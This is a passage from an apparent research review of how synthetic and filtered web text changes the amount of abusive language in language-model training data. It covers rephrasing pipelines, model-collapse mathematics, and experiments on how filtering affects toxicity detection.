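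La Cava and colleagues scored Reddit comments for how strongly they expressed conflict. In the discussion communities, machine-written comments scored lower than human ones, which the researchers attribute to efforts to stop chatbots from being confrontational. This is better evidence of sanitising than cheerfulness is, because it compares the same kind of text in the same places. But the score does not measure abuse, since people can disagree fiercely without insulting anyone. The comparison also covers only long comments.

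Longpre and colleagues compared web snapshots from 2013 to 2022, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, and found that the web was becoming slightly less toxic. Any further decline since 2022 would therefore not necessarily be due to language models.

### Text that developers make on purpose

Developers also add synthetic text to training sets deliberately. Good human text is limited, and training on the same pages many times brings diminishing returns. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers found they were repeating their most valuable data too often. For a later model, they expanded the supply by having a language model rephrase existing text on a large scale.

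This route could bring in more synthetic text than the web does. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model whose team generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. For comparison, Beam's training set contains 5.5 trillion distinct tokens of English web text. Trinity Large's full mix was 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. If all the synthetic text went into the mix once, it made up about 40% of the mix.

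Developers also reuse each other's synthetic text. About 70% of the corpus for *Motif 3* (2026) comes from Nemotron, a collection published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) took about half of its main training pool, 11.6 of 23 trillion tokens, from the web part of the same collection. That part mixes filtered human pages with synthetic ones, so neither figure measures how much of the training text is synthetic. But if the model that rewrote pages for NVIDIA softened the abuse in them, every developer who uses the collection gets the softened version.

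In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, a model rewrites each web document as a Wikipedia-style article, and a new model then trains on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while the source documents averaged 1,243. A limit of 1,024 tokens on each rewrite explains some of the difference, but the method inevitably leaves out some of the original content.

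Hostility is probably among them. In the experiment by Casula and colleagues, models given no instructions about tone turned roughly half of the hateful posts into harmless ones. A request for an encyclopedia article sets a neutral tone, so the comment thread about the refugee hostel might become a paragraph on "local opposition to the project". This is an inference, because there seem to be no published measurements of how toxic web pages are before and after such rewriting, or of how many hateful pages the model refuses to rewrite.

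How much this matters depends on whether developers keep the originals. In the Wikipedia example, the originals stay in the training set, so the rewrites only dilute the abuse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests whether a model still needs original web text alongside synthetic text. It also applies the same rewriting to high- and low-quality pages to see whether rewriting can turn poor pages into useful training text. A filter would normally remove many of those poor pages, so rewriting could bring a hostile forum thread back into the training set without its hostility.

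### Filters

Filters remove far more human text than synthetic text has so far replaced. For Beam, released in November 2026, Reflection started with 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text and kept 6.7 trillion. Deleting near-duplicates removed about half. Simple rules, such as limits on document and word length, then removed two-thirds of what remained, and a quality classifier removed over half of the rest.

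Most of these steps have nothing to do with harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions a filter for "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual material, and leaves detection of specific harms to future work. A well-written racist essay might therefore pass. The developers included well-written documents on taboo subjects in a small test of their quality classifier, apparently to check that it did not give them low scores because of their topic.

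Filters are more likely to remove ordinary abuse because it is untidily written. According to He and Govindan, Dolma's filter deletes lines that do not end in punctuation and rejects pages with a lot of repetition or too few common English words. Many abusive comments would fail these tests, and so would many friendly ones. Some corpora are also filtered for toxicity, including the one used to train the OLMo model that Wang and colleagues used.

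Not all developers are becoming stricter. Laguna's developers replaced a web filter that kept only the cleanest pages with one that kept many more, both to preserve variety and because strict filtering left too little text for a training run of more than 30 trillion tokens. The same shortage may lead other developers to accept rougher pages, although they could also generate more synthetic text.

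Offensive vocabulary survives filtering. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched a filtered version of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web dataset, for terms from a dictionary of slurs, curses and other abusive language. Exact-match searches for 53 German entries returned an average of about 5,300 documents per entry. Matches are not always abusive, however. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your trap" included a page from a humorous wiki, a collection of sayings and a mug for sale. The researchers also cite a 2021 estimate that 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages contained hate speech. That estimate and the dictionary search measure different things, so we cannot use them to work out what proportion of hateful pages a filter removes.

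### Forums and platforms that crawlers cannot reach

Crawlers never collect some abusive text, so it is missing before any filtering begins. According to Visokay and colleagues, Common Crawl misses text behind logins, inside apps and on sites that block crawlers, which excludes many major social media platforms even where anyone can read the posts. Publishers also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to collect their pages. Altemir Marinas and colleagues give the example of *The New York Times*, which blocks both OpenAI's crawler and Common Crawl's.

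When a large forum blocks crawlers, training sets lose the new posts people write there, including their arguments and insults. Commercial sites that still allow crawling, where machine text is most common, then make up a larger share of the data. Older corpora may still contain posts from before the block, so the missing language is mainly recent.

Developers can get some of this text by other means. Reflection, for instance, got part of Beam's web data from third-party providers, whose collections may include pages missing from Common Crawl. Researchers can also work from separate archives, as La Cava and colleagues did with Reddit comments. A model's training set may therefore contain more forum text than its Common Crawl data alone suggests.

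## What repeated training on model output does to rare language

Rare language can disappear when each new model trains only on the output of the one before, but developers do not train models that way. If every training set also contains human text, the share of harmful language should fall once and then level off, at a point that depends mostly on how much of the text is synthetic. Nobody seems to have measured this for abusive language, so the argument relies on mathematics and on small experiments with images and other kinds of text.

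### How a rare word disappears

Suppose people use a certain slur in one of every 1,000 cases of a particular context, and a training set contains 1,000 examples of that context. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes the slur. A model that learned purely by counting would then give the slur a probability of zero and never write it, so a second model trained only on the first one's output could not learn it either. If the slur survives the first round, it can be lost the same way in the next. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five.

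Real language models generalise from similar words and contexts, so they rarely give a word a probability of exactly zero. But the counting model is simple enough to allow proofs. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show that if each model in a chain is trained only on the previous model's output, later models will eventually produce only one word in any given context. The chance that a particular word is the one that remains equals its original probability. The slur therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the only word produced, and otherwise disappears.

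Overall variety declines much more slowly. One measure of it is the chance that two words drawn at random from the model are different. In Seddik and colleagues' formula, this chance shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n each round, where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, it would take almost 700 rounds to halve, and by then the slur would almost certainly be gone. A model's output can therefore look varied long after it has lost its rarest words.

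The term "model collapse" comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024; preprint 2023). They found that indiscriminate training on model output makes rare content, the "tails" of the original data, disappear in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) found that vocabulary, grammar and meaning all became less varied over successive rounds of training on model output.

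### What counts as collapse

The language-model experiment in the preprint is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a small model, on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on its own output. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on human-written test articles and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Arulandu, 2025), which lists the eight definitions of collapse, argues that this result does not show a loss of rare content. It counts the result as collapse only in another sense, because the later models also wrote text that the first model would never have produced.

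Such differences explain much of the disagreement about how serious the problem is. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One group of researchers called this collapse because the images had got worse, while another disagreed because the decline had stopped.

For harmful language, the definition of model collapse that matters is the loss of rare content, which average error measures poorly. If abuse makes up 1% of a test set and a model's error on abuse doubles, its average error may rise by only about 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely under realistic conditions, but they expect some rare content to be lost and say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

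They also estimate how long total collapse, when only one word is left, would take. In the counting model, the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the web holds so much text that people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. But a rare word can disappear much sooner, within a few rounds. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, add that the estimate depends on a large amount of text, which many languages and communities do not have.

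### What human text changes

Collapse is weaker when old data stays in the training set and when people keep adding new text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe experiments and proofs on the effect of keeping old data. Average error grows without limit if each round of synthetic data replaces everything before it, but stays bounded if synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data, even as the human share approaches zero. Some of the proofs also require that the output of synthetic data not grow too fast. The accumulation result is the best reason to doubt the more alarming forecasts, but it concerns average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that connected accumulation to the loss of rare content.

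A simulation by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, suggests that opinions can narrow even when all the human text remains. In each of 60 rounds, three chatbots read a random half of a shared pool of posts, answered a question about the future of Bitcoin, and added their answers to the pool. The pool started with 20 human posts and ended with those 20 plus 180 written by the models. By then, the distance in meaning between the three models' average answers had fallen by about three-quarters. The models only read the posts and did not train on them, so this is an analogy for what might happen in training.

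New human text slows the damage even when a model has rewritten all the older text. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained small Llama and Gemma models in stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the text from the previous stage, and the researchers added one portion of new human text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. With fewer than six stages, the researchers could not reliably observe collapse. Their tests covered factual recall, grammar and reasoning, which may degrade less than knowledge of rare slurs.

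For the counting model, Seddik and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far later models drift, on average, from the first one. Each round of training combines the same N human examples of a context with n examples from the latest model. To keep the limit below a chosen level, n can grow only as fast as the logarithm of N. With a large vocabulary, ten times as much human text allows only about two more synthetic examples per context.

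Amounts of synthetic text within this bound are certainly safe, but larger amounts may be safe too. Treating the bound as a strict limit would rule out nearly every modern training set. Seddik and colleagues also found that overall variety stays close to its original level even when synthetic examples far outnumber human ones, as long as there are many human ones. They then trained a small model on Shakespeare, letter by letter. Later models drifted further each round when trained on synthetic text alone, but stayed stable when the original text was mixed in.

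### Loss by chance and loss by selection

The counting model loses words by chance. Sampling can raise or lower a slur's probability in any round, but the expected probability stays the same. The only danger is that it reaches zero, because the slur then cannot return. More data makes this much less likely. With 10,000 examples of the context instead of 1,000, the chance of missing the slur in the first round drops from 37% to about 1 in 22,000.

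Sanitising always makes text milder. If models turn nine out of ten hostile passages into mild ones, they remove that share whether the training set has a thousand examples or a trillion. The estimate that collapse would take trillions of models is therefore no reason to worry less about sanitised text.

Sampling settings that favour common words also cause a systematic loss of rare ones, though they don't specifically target abusive language. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that the resulting text then becomes the next training set.

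### When people choose which outputs to keep

People rarely publish everything a model writes. They may ask for several versions and post the one they like best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when new models train on the chosen outputs. In the paper's theory, a user picks one of K outputs, and outputs with higher scores are more likely to be picked.

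As an illustration, suppose a user compares two replies and prefers a polite one to a hostile one nine times out of ten. If a share p of the model's replies is hostile, both replies are hostile with probability p², and the user has to pick a hostile one. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and the user then picks the hostile reply one time in ten. The hostile share of published replies is

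p² + 0.2p(1 − p)

If p is 4.3%, this comes to 1.0%. If a model is then trained only on those replies, and users choose in the same way, the figure falls to 0.2% in the next round and 0.04% in the one after. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if this continues, everything except the highest-scoring content eventually vanishes.

A kind of content can decline even if users do not object to it. In one of Ferbach and colleagues' image experiments, selection favoured pictures that a classifier could label confidently, whatever they showed. Some classes of object still became more common at the expense of others, presumably because the classifier recognised them more easily. Users who merely prefer clear, polished replies might likewise filter out hostile slang.

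Mixing in real data limits the change. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data when the synthetic share is below 1/K, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. The threshold is half for two outputs and a quarter for four. In an image test with one-third synthetic data, the classes stayed roughly equal in size.

However, that guarantee does little to protect rare content. With two outputs and a synthetic share of 24%, it allows a KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, of up to 0.38. Deleting every hostile text from a collection in which 4.3% are hostile, and leaving the rest unchanged, produces a divergence of only 0.044. The human-written part of the mixture protects rare content more simply, because it goes back in every round, whatever users prefer.

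*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds, again with images, that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model when someone maliciously chooses which outputs it is trained on. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows people's preferences to change along with the models and identifies this drift as a further risk. For example, readers who got used to polite machine text might select against hostility more strongly than before.

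### The loop in numbers

A simple formula can combine softening with the mixing of human and synthetic text. Let h be the harmful share of human text, s the synthetic share of each training set, and r the fraction of the previous training set's harmful share that survives in model-written text. If p(t) is the harmful share of the training set in round t, then

p(t+1) = (1 − s)h + s·r·p(t)

The first term is the harmful text that people contribute, and the second is what remains in the models' text. Over many rounds, the share settles at

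(1 − s)h / (1 − s·r)

These numbers are illustrative. The value of h is 4.3%, the share of documents in GPT-2's training data that scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, according to figures that Welbl and colleagues cite. The value of s is 0.24, the estimated share of AI-written or AI-edited pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot. The value of r, 0.1, is a guess. It assumes much heavier softening than Casula and colleagues found, since roughly half of the hateful posts in their study stopped being hateful.

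The first round gives 0.76 × 4.3% + 0.24 × 0.1 × 4.3%, or 3.37%, and repeating the loop forever lowers this only to 3.35%. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from dilution in the first round, when nearly clean text makes up about a quarter of the training set.

| Synthetic share (s) | After one round, r = 0.1 | Limit, r = 0.1 | Limit, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.07% | 4.07% | 4.17% |
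| 24% | 3.37% | 3.35% | 3.71% |
| 40% | 2.75% | 2.69% | 3.23% |
| 90% | 0.82% | 0.47% | 0.78% |
| 100% | 0.43% | 0% | 0% |

The 40% row is close to the synthetic share of Trinity Large's training mix, if its developers used all the synthetic text they made. Repeated training makes a noticeable difference only when synthetic text dominates the mix. At 90%, the harmful share falls to 0.82% in the first round and then to 0.47%. With no human text, the share falls tenfold each round, reaching about one document in 23,000 after three rounds and tending to zero.

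The formula assumes that people keep writing abuse at the same rate and that s stays constant. If the synthetic share rose, the limit would fall over time. The starting rate also varies by corpus. Only 0.6% of documents reached the same toxicity score in C4, a web corpus that had already been filtered to remove pages containing listed offensive words. Because all the results scale with h, using C4's rate would make every figure in the table about a seventh as large.

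The number of harmful examples need not fall when their share does, since synthetic text may be added to human text instead of replacing it. But this depends on how much text the developer can train on. Suppose a developer adds synthetic documents to a million human ones, 43,000 of them harmful, until 24% of the pool is synthetic. Training on the whole pool keeps all 43,000. Training on a random million documents from the pool leaves about 33,700 harmful ones, the same number as if synthetic text had replaced 240,000 of the human documents.

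### What a single share hides

The share of harmful text can hold steady while its content becomes narrower. If models wrote harmful text as often as people do, r would be 1 and the harmful share would stay at 4.3% for any s below 1. But if 90% of all text were synthetic, models would have written 90% of the harmful text too. Judging by the output that Pletenev and colleagues collected, much of their harmful text would repeat the same few swear words.

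Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) show a similar effect with pictures of clothing in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They retrained an image generator for six rounds on a mixture of real and generated pictures, after adding random disturbance to some of the generated ones. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The typical bags had become more varied, while other items had changed enough to fall within the loose "bag" category. A toxicity classifier could similarly miss the loss of explicit threats if mildly rude comments replaced them.

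Softening may also affect some kinds of abuse more than others. When the formula is applied to each kind separately, with a synthetic share of 24%, a kind of threat that models never reproduce settles at 76% of its share in human text, while an insult that they reproduce half the time settles at 86%. With a synthetic share of 90%, those figures fall to 10% and 18%. A regular supply of human text therefore preserves the variety of abusive language as well as its total amount. Chance matters more for the rarest items, since a slur that appears only a few times in a corpus can disappear when a developer replaces a quarter of the documents.

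Jarvis and colleagues argue that dialects and minority viewpoints will be among the first to disappear because they are already rare. African-American English, for example, makes up just 0.07% of C4's documents, according to an estimate that Welbl and colleagues cite. Jarvis and colleagues also worry about reclaimed words, slurs that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. A model that lost the friendly uses but kept some hostile ones might treat every use as abuse.

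Their own evidence is preliminary. They added text generated by GPT-2 to samples of several languages and measured how the model's perplexity changed. Perplexity generally changed more for less common languages, but it changed most for Swedish and Polish, which are not scarce online. They did not test slurs or dialects.

### Bias over several generations

Training on model output can also strengthen stereotypes. The biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues had two versions. In the main version, one model trained repeatedly on its own output. In the other, a fresh copy of the original pretrained model trained on each round's synthetic text, so errors could pass between rounds only through the text. The second version is closer to how developers work, since Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading model whose developers started from its predecessor's parameters.

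Bias still grew when each model started fresh, though less steadily, so the text alone was evidently enough to pass on some of it. When the models continued human-written openings, the score for the gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to a peak of 18.3, compared with 20.4 in the main version. The models also retained more general knowledge, with a final score of 39 instead of 32.

Perplexity, one of the usual warning signs, would have led a developer who relied on it to think the model was getting better. In the main version, it improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds, while a measure of gender stereotyping doubled. Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement may mean only that this text had become easier to predict.

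None of the study's tests measured whether the model could recognise harmful language. A later model could also absorb more stereotypes while training on fewer insults. A polite biography, for example, can repeat the assumption that nurses are women, and there is no obvious reason why sanitising the text would remove it.

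## What recognition loses when harmful text is removed from pretraining

Models become worse at recognising abuse when developers delete toxic documents from their pretraining data. The loss is small unless the filter is very strict, and it appears mainly on difficult test cases. Adding posts from an abusive forum improves recognition. These experiments are the closest evidence on how sanitised text might affect a later model, but they are only loosely comparable because a filter deletes documents, whereas a chatbot adds mild ones or replaces hostile ones with them. The models were also small, with at most 1.8 billion parameters.

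### Stricter and stricter filters

Longpre and colleagues ran the most extensive test. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, which is taken from a 2019 snapshot of the web, and on the Pile, which combines web pages with books, code, scientific papers and other sources. They scored each document's toxicity with Perspective API, removed every document above a cut-off, trained a model on the rest, and repeated the process with a lower cut-off. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and the last two rounds of DynaHate, and measured AUC-ROC (out of 100) on their test examples.

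The C4 results also cover a filter that removed documents containing any word on a list of obscenities, and another that removed the *least* toxic documents.

| Documents removed | Data removed | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 2.3% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% |
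| Above 0.9 | 5.1% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 14.2% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 24.2% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 39.2% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |
| Containing listed words | 21.4% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 7.8% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |

Removing up to a quarter of the data lowered scores by less than 2% on average. The strictest filter caused a much larger drop, nearly all of it on DynaHate. Subtracting an AUC-ROC score from 100 gives the percentage of pairs of hateful and harmless texts that the model ranks in the wrong order. That percentage rose by more than half in DynaHate's fourth round, from 15.8% to 24.4%, but only from 8.9% to 9.8% on ToxiGen.

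The sudden drop comes from a single model. The results were milder on the Pile, where the same cut-off removed 40% of the data but lowered the average by only 2.7%, and the fourth-round score fell from 84.1 to 81.3. The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for training on all of C4, and these differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames. The loss from the lightest filter is too small to distinguish from this variation. The loss from the strictest filter is about 5% with either set as the baseline, and the gain from removing the least toxic text also remains with either baseline.

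The scores probably changed by different amounts because some benchmarks are harder than others. A model may need more abusive text in its training data to judge DynaHate's deliberately tricky entries. ToxiGen's score may also have changed little because a machine wrote the text and it contains few slurs, but that explanation is weaker because the score on Social Bias Frames fell by only 1.8 points, and people wrote those posts, many of them on hate sites. A developer who tested only on ToxiGen would hardly have noticed the effect of deleting two-fifths of the corpus.

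### What else the filters removed

A filter that removes abuse also makes the corpus smaller, which could weaken a model by itself. Longpre and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so models given a smaller corpus saw less varied text but trained for just as long. Their other experiments suggest that corpus size was not the main cause of weaker toxicity detection. Removing all the code and mathematics from the Pile left 80.9% of the data, and detection improved by 0.2%. A toxicity filter that left almost the same amount, 80.7%, made detection 1.6% worse. On C4, a quality filter that kept only 45.6% of the data improved detection by 1.8%.

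However, the toxicity filters also removed good writing. Documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average, and a classifier rated their prose higher than that of low-scoring documents. Books help explain this, because novels contain swearing and sex but are also well edited. When the researchers removed only the books, about 7% of the Pile, detection fell by 1.3%.

Some of the loss in detection may reflect a generally weaker model. On question-answering tests unrelated to abuse, the C4 filter with a cut-off of 0.5 lowered the average score by 2.0%, about as much as it lowered detection. Removing the least toxic text raised question answering by 1.7% and detection by 1.4%. Only the strictest filter lowered detection clearly more than question answering, which fell by 2.7%. Percentage changes in two different measures are only roughly comparable.

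Welbl and colleagues provide better evidence of a specific loss. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered at several cut-offs, and a smaller model on the whole corpus. They measured how well each model predicted documents with different levels of toxicity. The table converts their results to perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Training data | Least toxic documents | Most toxic documents |
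|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | All of C4 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 85% of documents kept | 10.3 | 23.6 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 22% of documents kept | 11.8 | 33.8 |
| 417 million parameters | All of C4 | 12.8 | 18.4 |

The small model was worse than the strictly filtered large one at predicting harmless text but much better at predicting toxic text. A filter that merely made the large model weaker would not produce that pattern. Much of the damage also came from removing the first 15% of documents. (Cut-offs in the two studies are not comparable. Those 15% scored above 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues found 24% of C4 above 0.5, probably in part because their version of the corpus kept pages with listed obscenities.)

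Welbl and colleagues also tested how well the models recognise abuse, as distinct from predicting it, by training a toxicity classifier on the internal activations of the unfiltered model and of the most strictly filtered one. The classifier's F1 score was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the filtered one, a modest loss compared with the loss in prediction.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

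In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of a shrinking corpus by adding abusive text instead of removing it. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on a constant 20 billion or so tokens from C4, plus varying amounts of text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

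The models were tested without fine-tuning. Each prompt contained four worked examples, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether a statement from ToxiGen was toxic. The models got steadily better at this as the proportion of 4chan text rose, but their general knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The gain in detection is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of a generally better model.

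The versions with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 28% more. That probably does not explain their better recognition, because in the OLMo experiment by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, extra Reddit text without the toxic sentences brought no gain. A bigger limitation is that ToxiGen contains too few slurs to show how much better the models became at recognising the language people use on 4chan. The 4chan experiment also compares plentiful abuse with almost none, because C4 is filtered, whereas sanitised text is more likely to reduce abuse than to eliminate it.

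### Probes and entanglement

Li and colleagues used probes to find out what had changed inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the text toxic if the total is above a threshold. Probing doesn't change the model. If a probe is accurate, the activations must contain information about toxicity in a form that is easy to extract.

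OLMo 1B has 384 attention heads, small components that combine information from different words. The researchers fitted a separate probe to each head using four-fifths of 8,960 ToxiGen statements, then tested it on the rest. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads that reached the highest accuracies. This may matter more than the average, because anyone building a detector from the activations could use only the best heads.

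The proposed explanation is geometric. Researchers often think of a concept as a direction in the space of a model's activations. A model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E = max|v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j

where v_i and v_j are arrows of length 1 pointing in the directions of the two concepts. The product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. E is therefore 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

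Three lines through the centre of a clock face can represent toxicity, religion and politics. If they are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If religion moves to within 10 degrees of toxicity, the entanglement of both rises to 0.98, and a probe for toxicity will also respond to harmless sentences about prayer. If toxicity is instead 80 degrees from each of the other two, its entanglement is only 0.17, but religion and politics are just 20 degrees apart and have an entanglement of 0.94. Because all three lines lie on a flat surface, separating one concept from the rest pushes the others together.

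To test whether rare concepts become more entangled, Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on artificial sequences. It had four dimensions in which to represent 12 patterns, four of which were scarce. As the scarce patterns became more common in training, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. Reduced entanglement is a plausible explanation for the more accurate probes, but the researchers did not measure it in OLMo, so they did not show that the same thing happened with toxicity.

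Training on more abuse does not appear to stop a model from associating the names of groups with toxicity. The researchers listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained without 4chan text and 11 for the model trained with it. The first list also included "Gay", and the second included "Jew" and "Jews".

Adding 10% 4chan text to the training data also made the model's output more toxic when no further treatment was applied. Its toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 (out of 100) on ToxiGen prompts and from 31 to 46 on RealToxicityPrompts. But the toxicity was easier to suppress afterwards. When the researchers shifted the activations slightly away from the toxic direction, the 4chan-trained model's score on ToxiGen prompts fell to 16, compared with 36 for the model trained on clean text. Training on pairs of preferred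 and rejected answers brought the scores to 27 and 39 respectively, while ordinary fine-tuning left the two models almost equal, at 38 and 39. At higher proportions of 4chan text, the output after the shift became more toxic again, but stayed less toxic than the clean model's.

### Dialects and mentions of minorities

Toxicity filters also remove harmless text by and about minorities, because their classifiers and word lists respond to dialect and to the names of groups. Welbl and colleagues found that their unfiltered model predicted tweets in African-American English much less accurately than tweets in the English typical of white Americans, with perplexities of about 250 and 120, and that filtering widened the gap. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. It had predicted sentences about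 Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans, but filtering worsened its predictions for Hispanic Americans more than for any other ethnic group in the test.

Filtering could affect recognition too, because a filter that reacts to a word removes its friendly uses along with the hostile ones. In text generated by the strictly filtered model, 30% of the passages that Perspective API scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring passages harmless.

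Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. One filter, the list of sexual and obscene words that the makers of C4 used, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). This part of the audit included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these percentages are not removal rates for ordinary text. They show that the word list played a larger part in flagging sentences about transgender people than sentences about cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% and 5.7% respectively.

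Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, since the researchers chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.46 after allowing for chance.

All four filters missed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge, a guard model (a classifier that checks a chatbot's input and output), flagged as toxic or demeaning. If filters delete harmless mentions of a group more reliably than hostile ones, hostile mentions could make up a larger share of what a model learns about that group.

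### Why Meta left Llama 2's data alone

Meta did no additional filtering of toxic text from the training data of its Llama 2 models, according to its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023). It wanted the models to be useful for more tasks, such as hate speech classification, and to avoid the "accidental demographic erasure" of minorities that excessive filtering can cause. A third reason was that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples during safety training.

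The report cites earlier research for this claim but gives no hate speech classification results, so it is evidence of what Meta expected rather than what happened. Meta also had relatively little toxic text to remove. A classifier gave only about 0.2% of the English documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. But it averaged scores across lines, so a long page with one vicious comment would have scored low. Meta was still able to train a polite chatbot with the abuse left in, as Llama 2 Chat's softened paraphrases showed.

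*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) examined 55 technical reports and related papers and identified eight strategies for filtering harmful content. For the multilingual model described in *Apertus* (2025), developers removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages. The C4 filter that removed about the same share lowered detection by 0.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. The classifiers and corpora differ, so this result is only a rough guide to how the Apertus filter affected detection.

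### Whether size or fine-tuning closes the gap

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no attempt to repeat these detection tests with much larger models. The best recent evidence on scale comes from medical text, which Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed it from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and fitted probes to see whether the models could still distinguish it from other text. Small filtered models were worse at this than unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as the models grew.

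Probes on the filtered models still had trouble with finer distinctions, such as telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise medicine as a whole because it is unfamiliar, without having learned anything about it. They expect toxicity to be harder to recognise, because most of the words in toxic text also appear in harmless contexts in a filtered model's training data, which makes unfamiliarity a weaker clue. If they are right, a large model trained on sanitised text might detect that a rant full of slurs is unusual but still confuse a threat with an insult.

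Removing medical documents from pretraining hurt larger models more than smaller ones at predicting medical text. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without those documents did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Longpre and colleagues compared two models and found that a lack of recent text also hurt the larger one more. Medicine may be a poor guide to abuse, however, because *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering removes precise knowledge much more effectively than general tendencies such as toxicity. Recognising abuse probably depends on both precise knowledge, such as the meaning of a rare slur, and a broader sense of hostility that a model can pick up from novels and news reports.

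Fine-tuning on labelled examples does not fully repair the loss. Longpre and colleagues measured their scores after 10,000 fine-tuning steps of 128 examples each, enough for many passes through a dataset the size of DynaHate. More training on the missing text may work better. When Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical articles, the models eventually predicted such text as well as unfiltered ones did, and larger models needed less of this training relative to their pretraining. Training on many human-written posts might likewise restore a model's grasp of abuse, but these experiments did not test that.

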